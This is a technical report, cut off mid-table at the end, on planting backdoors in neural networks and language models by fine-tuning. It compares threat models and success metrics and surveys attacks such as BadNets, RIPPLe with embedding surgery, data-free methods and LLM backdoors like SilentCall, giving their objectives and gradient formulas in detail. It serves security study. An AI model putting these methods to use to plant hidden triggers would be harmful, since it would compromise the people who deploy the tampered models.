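# What an attacker must know to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning: training data, model parameters and auxiliary data

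## How fine-tuning can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor. A sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text can serve as a trigger. The attacker also chooses how the model responds to the trigger, which is called the target output. In most experiments the target output is a wrong label, but Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, also altered an image-captioning model so that it gave pictures with the trigger a caption about a woman holding a cat in her kitchen.

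*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor attack of this kind. The attacker in *BadNets* trained the victim's model and held all the training data. Many real attackers would have less. Someone who downloads a finished model may have none of its training data and would then need other data to train on. Which data is suitable depends on what it has to do.

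### Parameters, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Most of them are weights, by which each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training changes the parameters but leaves the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect) fixed. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user specifies the architecture. The attacker therefore can't build the backdoor in the obvious way, by adding a separate trigger detector to the network, and has to fit all of it into the parameter values.

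Training sets the model's parameters using a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training algorithm calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss on a handful of examples, makes the changes, and repeats this many times.

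Pre-training is the first round of training and takes the most computation, because it uses a large, general dataset. FaceNet, a face-recognition model that Lv and colleagues cite, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the parameters of a finished model, usually on far less data and often updating only the last few layers. In 2017 Gu and colleagues wrote that pre-training takes weeks on many processors and fine-tuning a few hours on one. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model saves the same computation and runs the same algorithm as an honest user, but trains on different examples.

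### The basic objective

The recipe in *BadNets* is short. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the labels that the attacker wants, puts them in with the rest and trains on the mixture with the ordinary loss. Gu and colleagues did not write a special formula for this, and they did not need one, since a sum over a mixed dataset is just the sum over its two parts. Lv and colleagues write the parts out. In slightly different notation:

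$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The clean term on the left is computed over ordinary examples $D$, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, and is small when the model still classifies them correctly. The trigger term on the right is computed over the inputs $P$ that the attacker chose. $T$ adds the trigger to each of these inputs, and $y_t$ is the target label, regardless of what the input shows. This term is small when the model gives the target label to inputs with the trigger.

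Suppose the training data contains a photograph of Ana labelled "Ana" and a copy with a trigger added, labelled "Ben". A model that ignores the trigger might give Ana a probability of 0.99 and Ben 0.001 on both pictures, which makes its loss 0.01 on the clean picture and 6.9 on the triggered one. A model that answers "Ben" to everything has these two losses reversed. Only a model that answers "Ana" without the trigger and "Ben" with it can reduce the total loss to about 0.02, so training pushes the parameters towards that solution.

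The wrong label on the copy helps the attack succeed. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested the same attack with the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. The attack mostly failed, exceeding 50% success for only one class at a poisoning rate of 25%. The model could classify those images from their content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

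The original attack, which used wrong labels, worked very well on small problems. Gu and colleagues first tested it on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and the model missed the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then tested a detector for U.S. traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a sticky note. The altered detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. One also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow note on the sign.

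The two terms trade off against each other, though. In the digit experiments, a larger share of triggered images in the training set lowered the error on triggered inputs but raised it on clean ones.

### Three jobs for the attacker's data

Each term of the objective needs examples for a different reason. The trigger term needs enough varied inputs with the same trigger and the same target for the model to link the two and ignore the rest of the picture. The clean term needs examples that preserve performance on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on triggered examples alone would overwrite much of what the model had learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Lv and colleagues note that the test samples developers publish with a model are generally too few to prevent it.

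The attacker has only these two jobs when the victim deploys the altered model directly, because the victim then runs the same parameters the attacker produced. The attacker still faces a small uncertainty, because the victim may test the model on a private validation set and reject it if its accuracy is too low. Gu and colleagues include this check in their scenario and assume that the attacker never sees the validation set. The model must therefore perform well on clean examples of the task that the attacker hasn't seen, as well as on the attacker's own.

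A third job arises when the victim fine-tunes the model before using it. If $\theta$ stands for the attacker's parameters and $D_v$ for the victim's data, the model that finally runs has the parameters

$$\theta' = \text{FineTune}(\theta, D_v),$$

and the backdoor has to work at $\theta'$. The attacker controls only $\theta$. Data now has to help anticipate the victim's training, either by resembling $D_v$ or by standing in for it well enough that the attacker can produce a change that lasts. Even the target output becomes uncertain, since the victim's classes may not exist yet when the attacker does the work.

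Gu and colleagues also tested this second scenario. They took a U.S. traffic-sign network with a backdoor and adapted it to Swedish signs, as a user might. The Swedish dataset had five classes and the U.S. one had three, so they aimed only to make the new model misclassify triggered signs, without choosing the wrong answer it would give. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a U.S. network without a backdoor. On triggered signs it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor had survived, but its effect was much weaker than in the U.S. model, where a backdoor of this type had cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%. The researchers could strengthen the effect by amplifying the neurons that fired only for the trigger. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 lowered the Swedish model's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered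 signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

This user retrained only the last three layers, which helped the attacker a great deal. The neurons that detected the trigger were in earlier layers, which the retraining did not change, so they still fired in the Swedish model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the early evidence and concluded that basic backdoors can remain harmful when the victim retrains only the final layer, while fine-tuning the entire model "virtually eliminated" them. That finding concerned attacks from 2017 and 2018, which were designed without considering how the victim might retrain the model. By the time of the survey, other researchers had begun to design triggers that would persist through retraining.

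### One face-recognition model, from developer to user

Lv and colleagues illustrate their attack with a face-recognition model that passes through three pairs of hands. A developer trains it on photographs of people and uploads it to a model repository, a public site from which anyone can download trained models. An attacker with inside access to the repository takes the model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and puts the altered version back. A user downloads it and installs it as the lock on a building. The attacker can then walk up to the camera with the trigger and enter as someone else. (In an experiment of 2017 that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the trigger for a simplified face-recognition system was a pair of glasses.)

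In this example, the attacker acts twice, first to modify the model and later at the door. The developer has kept the training photographs private, as developers of such systems often do, so the attacker knows the model's parameters but doesn't have the data it was trained on.

| Party | Data in hand | Power over the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The photographs that trained the model | Sets the original values |
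| Attacker at the repository | Only auxiliary data, such as images from public sources | Reads and changes them before the user's download |
| User who deploys directly | Perhaps some photographs for a test | Could change them, but leaves them as they are |
| User who fine-tunes first | Downstream data: photographs of the building's own staff | Changes some or all of them after the attacker has finished |

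An attacker's access to the data and parameters depends on their role in training. The malicious trainer in *BadNets* works for the user under contract and receives the training data with the job, so the attacker has both the data and the parameters. An attacker who can only insert examples into the developer's dataset cannot change the parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues call control over training examples data poisoning and control over the parameters model poisoning. Attackers also differ in how much of the training data they know, from the full set to none.

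The step at the repository was plausible when Gu and colleagues examined one in 2017. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of such models, listed 39 of them. The researchers found 22 entries without a checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file has arrived unaltered. For another, widely used model, the checksum did not match the file. They suspected that the author had forgotten to update the entry, but nobody seemed to have noticed the mismatch, and none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned it.

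### Clean performance and attack success rate

Two measurements describe the result of an attack. The first, clean performance, is how well the model does its normal task on inputs without the trigger. For a classifier, this is usually its accuracy. The useful figure is the change from the original model. Suppose the lock has to tell ten employees apart and the test set holds 100 photographs of each. If the original model identifies 950 of the 1,000 correctly and the altered one identifies 940, clean accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, from 95% to 94%.

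A small drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop in one class. In *BadNets*, one traffic-sign detector, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, lost 2.9 points of average accuracy on clean images but 12 points on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. Turner and colleagues define it as a conditional probability:

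$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_t \;\big|\; y \neq y_t\big]$$

The condition after the bar excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. When Ben is the target, the test uses the 900 photographs of the other nine employees. If the model labels 630 of them "Ben" once they carry the trigger, the ASR is 630/900, or 70%.

Now leave the condition out and add the trigger to Ben's own 100 photographs as well. The model will very likely label these "Ben", as it did before the attack. The count becomes 730 out of 1,000, and the rate rises to 73% although the backdoor is no stronger. In general, if the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set and a fraction $r$ of its triggered inputs get the target label, the rate over all inputs is

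$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR} + \pi r.$$

The distortion is modest with ten equal classes but serious with two. For example, suppose a lock sorts people only into "admit" and "refuse", with 500 photographs of each and "admit" as the target. A backdoor that works on 350 of the 500 photographs the lock should refuse has an ASR of 70%, but the rate over all inputs is 85% if the lock also admits the 500 it should. A model without a backdoor would have a rate over all inputs of about 50%. Where $r$ is close to 1, a reader can undo the inflation by subtracting $\pi$ from the published rate and dividing the result by $1-\pi$.

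Papers differ on whether the attack success rate (ASR) includes inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, counts only test inputs from outside that class, as Turner and colleagues do. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines the rate over all triggered inputs and mentions no exclusion. Lv and colleagues also define it over all triggered inputs, and they report the ASR of models that nobody had attacked: 10.31% on a ten-class image dataset and 50.73% on film reviews with two classes. These values are close to one tenth and one half, the target class's share of a balanced dataset, so the count probably included the target class, though ordinary misclassifications also contribute to such a baseline. The 2017 paper counts a triggered input as a success only if the model gives the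 target label a probability above 0.85, which can make the rate lower than a plain count of labels would.

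## How to compare the strength of attacker assumptions

Clean performance and attack success rate describe the altered model, but not what the attacker needed to produce it. Two attacks may both reach a 100% success rate, one with the victim's whole dataset and the other with only pictures from the internet, but far more people could carry out the second. A threat model sets out these requirements by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and control. A weak threat model assumes the attacker has little knowledge, access or control, and papers often present a new attack as an advance because it works under a weaker threat model. To check such a claim, a reader has to compare several kinds of knowledge and power, since an attacker can have one without the others.

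### Six axes

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, distinguish an attacker's knowledge (what they can see) from their capabilities (what they can alter). The first axis is knowledge of data, which covers three datasets: the pre-training data, the developer's task data and the downstream data. In the door lock example, an employee could photograph the colleagues who will appear in the downstream data without seeing the other two datasets. Partial knowledge also counts. Grosse and colleagues note that someone attacking an image classifier may succeed with images of roughly the right kind, even if the victim never trained on them.

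Attacker assumptions also differ in whether the attacker can read the model's parameters and whether they can change them. In *BadEngram* (2026), which attacks language models that have a separate memory component, the attacker can read the whole model but change only the memory tables and the parameters that connect them to the rest. If the developer distributes the memory as its own file, the attacker can replace that file and leave the main model untouched. Being able to read the parameters is usually called white-box access, but papers use the term loosely. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, applies it to an attacker who can manipulate the training dataset. Readers therefore have to check what a "white-box" attacker can see and whether they can also change it.

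Control of training is a fourth axis. In *SilentCall* (2026), the attacker trains and publishes the model, and therefore chooses the examples, the loss and the length of training. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker is an outside supplier who contributes a small fraction of the examples the victim uses to fine-tune a language model. The victim runs the training and chooses hyperparameters such as the size of each parameter update and the number of passes over the data.

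Knowledge of those settings is the fifth axis, and it matters whenever the victim trains after the attacker has finished. The backdoor in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network survived partly because the user retrained only the last three layers. An attacker who knows this in advance can place the backdoor in the earlier layers, while one who doesn't needs a backdoor that survives many kinds of training. Even such a backdoor has limits, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* makes no claim about extreme settings, such as very few training steps.

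The last axis is computing power. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor in Seconds*, measured how long it takes to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning an image classifier. It took 2.4 hours on a dataset of traffic signs and 19.5 hours on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Lv and colleagues reduced the average time to plant a backdoor from 77.94 hours to 1.43 by removing redundant images from their substitute data.

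In practice, these powers come in combinations. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into four types by access. The first type adds malicious examples to the fine-tuning data but can't change the parameters directly, which Li and colleagues call the most common assumption in current research. The second reads and edits the parameters. The third publishes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that users download and merge into a model they already have. The fourth uses a company's fine-tuning service, uploading data and observing the outputs without seeing the model's parameters. Li and colleagues separately consider what the attacker knows about the downstream task and its data, the victim's settings and the victim's defences.

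These assumptions concern planting the backdoor. Using it later takes a different kind of access. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has white-box access during training but afterwards only needs to send the model inputs, as any user can. Some attackers don't even need to send inputs. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is the year 2026 in the model's system settings, so the backdoor activates when the calendar reaches that year, without the attacker controlling the user's prompts or the computer on which the model runs.

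### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

Let $A_i$ stand for everything that threat model $A$ grants the attacker on axis $i$. Then $A$ is at least as weak as $B$ if it grants nothing on any axis that $B$ withholds:

$$A \preceq B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A_i \subseteq B_i \ \text{ for every axis } i$$

An attacker under $B$ can do everything that an attacker under $A$ can, so any attack that works under $A$ also works under $B$. Two threat models can't be ranked this way if each gives the attacker something that the other doesn't, so mathematicians would call the ranking a partial order.

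Two recent threat models form such a pair. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker can read and change every parameter of a language model and has a small reference collection of text, but sees none of the victim's private training data. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the attacker is a data supplier who can add examples to the victim's training set but cannot directly change the model's parameters. Neither attacker could carry out the other's attack. For example, someone at a model repository may be unable to add examples to a company's dataset, and a freelance data supplier may be unable to alter the repository's files.

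Both threat models are weaker than the one in *BadNets*, where a malicious trainer holds all the training data and sets all the parameters. It is therefore fair to claim that either attack needs less than *BadNets* does, but that claim doesn't show which of the two has the weaker threat model.

Attackers can't always be ranked by their data alone. Suppose one attacker has 15 photographs of the people who will use the door lock, and another has a million photographs of animals and furniture. The first attacker's photographs are more relevant, but the second has more of them, and neither collection contains the other. Which attacker is better placed depends on the method of attack.

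A points system for the axes would produce a full ranking, but only by fixing how much of one resource equals a given amount of another. Finetuning-Activated Backdoors (FAB), an attack developed by Gloaguen and colleagues and described by Li and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. The attacker simulates the victim's fine-tuning many times and adjusts the parameters so that the backdoor appears only after the victim has trained the model. This requires no knowledge of the victim's data or settings, but the simulation adds substantial computation, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested FAB only on models with at most 3 billion parameters. Whether FAB has a weaker threat model than an attack that assumes more knowledge and less computing depends on whether knowledge or computing is harder to get, which varies between attackers.

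### Three grades of data knowledge

Researchers who work on language models often grade an attacker's access to data on a three-level scale from *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021). Under *full data knowledge*, the attacker has the dataset on which the user will run the model. Under *domain shift*, the attacker has only proxy data from a similar task. Under *data-free*, the attacker has no data for any related task and uses general text instead, which in the paper is passages from Wikipedia.

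To see how each grade affects the attack, Yang and colleagues applied the *BadNets* recipe at all three. They started with BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification, and trained a clean version for each of several tasks. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of each version on data containing a rare word as the trigger. Three tasks were to judge whether a review was favourable, using short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) or product reviews (Amazon). In QNLI the model classifies whether a passage answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs, in per cent, with the source of the proxy data in brackets.

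| Model's task | Before the attack | Full data knowledge | Domain shift | Data-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 91.51 | 92.09 (IMDb), 88.30 (Amazon) | 62.39 |
| IMDb | 93.58 | 88.56 | 91.72 (SST-2), 91.34 (Amazon) | 50.08 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 96.42 | 96.46 (SST-2), 96.46 (IMDb) | 89.25 |
| QNLI | 91.56 | 90.08 | 48.22 (QQP) | 52.70 |
| QQP | 91.41 | 89.96 | 26.97 (QNLI) | 43.23 |

The trigger was easy to teach in all but two cases, both data-free. The attack success rate, which here excludes inputs already in the target class, was 81.54% on SST-2 and 21.98% on Amazon in those two cases, and at least 98.5% in the rest. Lack of data mostly hurt clean performance. After the data-free attack on IMDb, the model did no better than chance on clean reviews.

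The domain-shift results vary a great deal. For film reviews, other reviews served about as well as the task's own data, and on IMDb they did less damage. For the sentence-pair tasks, proxy data was worse than Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the different relations between the sentences in the two datasets: teaching a QNLI model to compare questions made it lose what it had learned about answers. Both datasets contain pairs of sentences and both have two labels, so an attacker might easily have taken one for a good proxy for the other. "Similar task" is a judgement, and a threat model that grants proxy data should name the dataset. (The paper's own attack lost almost no clean accuracy at any grade, because it changed only the parameters that represent the trigger word.)

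What the grades mean also depends on the victim's plans. Full data knowledge means having the task data if the victim deploys the model as it is, and the downstream data if the victim fine-tunes it first. Yang and colleagues also tested the second case, again with the *BadNets* recipe among the attacks. When the attacker used IMDb and the victim then fine-tuned on SST-2, the success rate after the victim's training was 94.16%. When the attacker used SST-2 and the victim fine-tuned on IMDb, it was 34.60%, compared with 98.59% for an attacker who had IMDb itself. They suspect that text length caused the drop, since the training examples averaged 10 words in SST-2 and 234 in IMDb. They ran no data-free test with later fine-tuning, so their evidence for data-free attacks applies only to models that the victim deploys directly.

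### What "data-free" can mean

Yang and colleagues call an attack data-free although it uses 20,000 passages of text. The term is normally used this way. Lv and colleagues took it from research on transferring knowledge between models, where it means having no access to the original training or test data. Their attacker has no data related to the model's task but can collect any number of unrelated images, which this report calls substitute data. The equivalent for a language model is general text, which is easy to get and still shares grammar and vocabulary with the inputs that the victim's model will receive.

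*A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "data-free" in a narrower sense, to mean that the attacker has only the samples that the model should misclassify. In the paper's example, Alice isn't registered with a face-recognition lock, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on photographs of her until it identifies her as Candy, who is registered. The attacker also uses these photographs to preserve the model's normal behaviour, through a distillation loss that penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Alice's own face produces the wrong answer without an added trigger, so the attack only just fits the usual definition of a backdoor. The paper also uses a less demanding standard for success than most, considering the attack complete when its success rate is comparable to the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 63.1% for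 one of the three models.

These two kinds of data-free attacker can't be ranked against each other, because each has data the other lacks. Lv and colleagues' attacker has a large collection of unrelated images but no photographs of faces. Wang and colleagues' attacker has some face photographs, though of someone the model wasn't trained to recognize. Their attack improved when they also gave the attacker a large collection of unrelated images.

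Guo and colleagues call their attack both data-free and training-free. The attacker inserts a small lookup table into an image model. When the trigger appears in a set position, the table replaces the model's internal description of the picture with a stored description of another picture. The attacker needs one image from the target class to make the stored description, and that image might well count as task data elsewhere. The attack also adds a part to the model, so it would not work where the user specifies the architecture, as in *BadNets*.

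*DFB* (2023) uses "data-free" for an attacker who supplies training examples but has seen none of the victim's training data. The term refers only to what the attacker has seen. This attacker knows just the labels of the classes under attack, whereas earlier attacks that kept every label correct, like those of Turner and colleagues, generally relied on some of the victim's training data.

Taken literally, the term would mean that the attacker uses no examples of any kind and calculates the new parameter values directly. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao et al., 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate with a negligible loss in classification performance. Without examples, the attacker has no data to teach the model the trigger or preserve its clean performance, so the attack depends entirely on access to the parameters.

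### The main attacks side by side

RIPPLe (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives a language model a backdoor meant to survive the victim's fine-tuning. BadEdit (2024) writes the link between trigger and target output into a few layers of a language model, much as other methods correct a single fact. In the table, "direct use" means that the threat model assumes the victim runs the altered model without further training.

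| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Power over the model | Victim's later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, malicious trainer | All the task data | Sets every parameter, within the user's architecture | Direct use |
| RIPPLe | Downstream or proxy data | Reads and changes the parameters | Expected, and built into the loss |
| Yang and colleagues | Task data, proxy data or general text | Reads all the parameters, changes those for one word | Direct use, or fine-tuning if the attacker has downstream or proxy data |
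| Lv and colleagues | Substitute data | Reads and changes the parameters | Direct use |
| Wang and colleagues | Only the samples to be misclassified | Reads and changes the parameters | Direct use |
| Guo and colleagues | One image from the target class | Reads the parameters, adds a lookup table | Direct use |
| BadEdit | About 15 samples | Reads the parameters, edits a few layers | Backdoor persists in its developers' tests |
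| FAB | Auxiliary data for the simulation | Reads and changes the parameters | Required, with data and settings unknown |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | A small reference collection of text | Reads and changes the parameters | Direct use |
| *SilentCall* | About 9,000 conversations generated by a language model | Trains and publishes the model | Direct use |
| *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* | Examples that enter the victim's downstream data | None | Required, with settings chosen by the victim |

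Most attacks that need little data require full access to the model's parameters. The exception is an attack by a data supplier, who doesn't need that access but must get examples into the victim's training set. Every attack in the table requires parameter access, the ability to add training examples, or both.

The table compares only what each attack requires, and an attack with modest requirements may not work. BadEdit, which edits a model's parameters directly, did well on models from GPT-2-XL (2019) to Llama-2-13B (2023). Li and colleagues ran representative attacks under uniform conditions and found that attacks of this type lost much of their effect on modern open models.

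### How realistic the assumptions are

When two threat models can't be ranked, it helps to compare how often each situation occurs. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who worked with AI about this between April and July 2023. They recruited participants through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts. About three quarters of the participants' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe.

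Of the participants, 48.1% said that they fine-tuned models from third parties, and 24.3% said that they used no third-party models. Grosse and colleagues compared this with an existing review of 32 papers on backdoors, of which 12, or 37.5%, considered a victim who fine-tunes someone else's model. The gap between the two percentages means little, because one counts participants and the other counts papers. But the answers show that victims commonly train a model after the attacker has finished with it, a case that most of the papers had not studied.

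The survey also supports the assumption that attackers lack the victim's data. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases and had access in 6.6%. In only 4.7% of cases, they could access the training data and also submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to use a backdoor personally. Of the participants, 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% said that it was public. An outsider can therefore rarely alter a company's finished model directly. An attacker who reads and changes parameters is most plausible earlier, when the company gets the model it will fine-tune.

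These figures leave out attacks by data suppliers, because a company can keep its final dataset private and still have collected part of it from public sources. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Of the 32 papers, 20 assumed that the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10.7% of participants drew that much of their data from public sources, while 20.4% drew less than 10%. Attacks that need only a small fraction of the examples fit these companies better.

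The survey is three years old, and it measured how many victims could receive a tampered model, not how many did. Recent papers rely on assumptions for the rest. *SilentCall* assumes that users choose models from public repositories by their reported benchmark scores and don't inspect the parameters. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model typically can't examine its training data or compare its parameters with the original's. The assumption about training data is reasonable, since publishers often keep it private, but the one about parameters is weaker. Anyone who has downloaded an open model has its parameters and can compare them with the original's if those are also public. The result is hard to interpret, though, because fine-tuning without a backdoor changes the parameters too.

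An attacker must also get the altered model to the victim. Anyone can upload a new model under their own name, as in *SilentCall*, but replacing a file that people already trust is harder. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* suggests this could happen through a malicious maintainer, a hijacked publishing account or an interception between the download site and the user. *BadEngram* assumes that the victim's system accepts the altered file, and leaves aside the integrity checks that might reject it.

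## Attacks that use the victim's task data or similar data

Nearly half of the people in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned models from someone else, so an attacker who tampers with a model often has to anticipate the victim's training. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studies this situation for text classifiers. The attacker changes the parameters of a pre-trained language model and publishes it, perhaps on a site that claims to mirror the original download. The victim fine-tunes the model on clean data and uses it, for example, as a spam filter. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, spam containing the trigger word gets through the filter.

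The attacker knows the victim's task but not the victim's training settings, such as the learning rate. Kurita and colleagues tested two cases. In full data knowledge, the attacker has the victim's dataset, which is realistic when that dataset is public. In domain shift, the attacker has a dataset for a similar task from a different domain. Yang and colleagues later added a data-free case, in which the attacker has no data for the task.

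### The two-level objective

Let $\mathcal{L}_P$ be the poisoning loss, which is small when the model gives the target label to triggered inputs. The attacker wants it to be small after the victim's fine-tuning:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_P\big(\text{FineTune}(\theta, D_v)\big)$$

Fine-tuning minimises a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, on the victim's clean data $D_v$. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the victim's, which makes it a bi-level optimisation problem. Ordinary training can't solve it directly, because the attacker would have to run the victim's entire fine-tuning to score each candidate $\theta$. The attacker must also preserve clean performance, because the victim may become suspicious if the altered model fine-tunes noticeably worse than the original.

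The simplest shortcut is to ignore the victim's training and minimise $\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)$ with the *BadNets* recipe (plain poisoning for short). Catastrophic forgetting can make this fail in two ways. The attacker's training on poisoned examples can damage what the model learned in pre-training, which leaves the victim with a worse classifier. The victim's fine-tuning can also erase the backdoor. The victim's dataset contains no triggers, so $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the same whether or not the backdoor works, and updates that improve the clean task can break the link between trigger and target.

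Fine-tuning doesn't always erase all of the attacker's changes, because it starts from the attacker's parameters and usually stops after a few passes over the data. If it always ended at the same parameters regardless of where it started, those changes would have no effect.

### The gradient penalty

A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast a loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of the victim's training moves the parameters against the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the poisoning loss is roughly the movement of each parameter times the slope of $\mathcal{L}_P$ in that parameter, added up over all parameters:

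$$\mathcal{L}_P\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)-\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)$$

The product on the right is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If it is positive, the victim's step also lowers the poisoning loss and so strengthens the backdoor, while a negative value means the step weakens the backdoor. The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$.

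Suppose a model has only two parameters, the poisoning gradient is $(1,-2)$, the fine-tuning gradient is $(1,1)$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The victim's step lowers both parameters by 0.1. Lowering the first reduces the poisoning loss by 0.1, but lowering the second raises it by 0.2, so to first order the loss rises by 0.1. The formula gives the same result, since the inner product is $1\times1+(-2)\times1=-1$ and $-0.1\times(-1)=0.1$.

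RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, adds a penalty for this conflict to the attacker's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\;-\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, so the penalty in the example is $\lambda\times1$. If the inner product were positive, the penalty would be zero, so RIPPLe discourages conflicting gradients but does not reward gradients that agree.

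The attacker needs the downstream data to calculate $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, but can estimate it from proxy data. The estimate doesn't have to match the victim's gradient exactly, as long as it conflicts with the poisoning gradient in much the same places. Even with the victim's data, the penalty is limited because it describes only one step from $\theta$. A victim who fine-tunes on tens of thousands of examples takes several thousand steps, and both gradients change along the way.

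### Embedding surgery

A language model stores a vector of parameters, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the victim's data, so an attacker who picks a rare trigger word can expect its embedding to stay almost the same.

Embedding surgery gives the trigger a better starting embedding before RIPPLe begins. The attacker trains a simple classifier on word counts to find ten words associated with the target class. Kurita and colleagues favoured common words because they suspected these would transfer better between domains. The attacker then fine-tunes a separate clean model, averages its embeddings for the ten words and assigns the average to the trigger. In a sentiment model, the trigger starts with roughly the meaning of "great", "excellent" and "perfect".

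An attacker can choose a rare trigger using general word frequencies, but needs labelled examples of the task to find the ten words. How well a proxy dataset can supply these words depends on the task. Film, restaurant and product reviews all yielded "great", "excellent", "perfect", "best" and "amazing". For legitimate email, two collections yielded lists with no word in common. Messages from the company Enron yielded "vince", "louise" and fragments of the company's name, while Lingspam yielded "linguistics", "language" and several punctuation marks.

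### The cost of proxy data

Kurita and colleagues attacked BERT on three tasks. The target label was "positive" for sentiment (SST-2), "not toxic" for toxicity (OffensEval) and "not spam" for email (Enron). They used five rare letter strings as triggers and inserted more of them into longer texts: one per text in SST-2 (about 11 words on average), three in OffensEval (about 32 words) and 30 in Enron (about 328 words). Half of the examples in the attacker's poisoned dataset contained triggers. The victim then fine-tuned all the parameters on clean data, in three passes with a learning rate of 0.00002.

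Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate after the victim's fine-tuning, then clean performance, both in per cent. The success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Clean performance is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other two tasks. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its examples that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Without an attack, the figures were 4.2 / 92.9 for sentiment, 7.3 / 80.2 for toxicity and 0.4 / 99.0 for spam.

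| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
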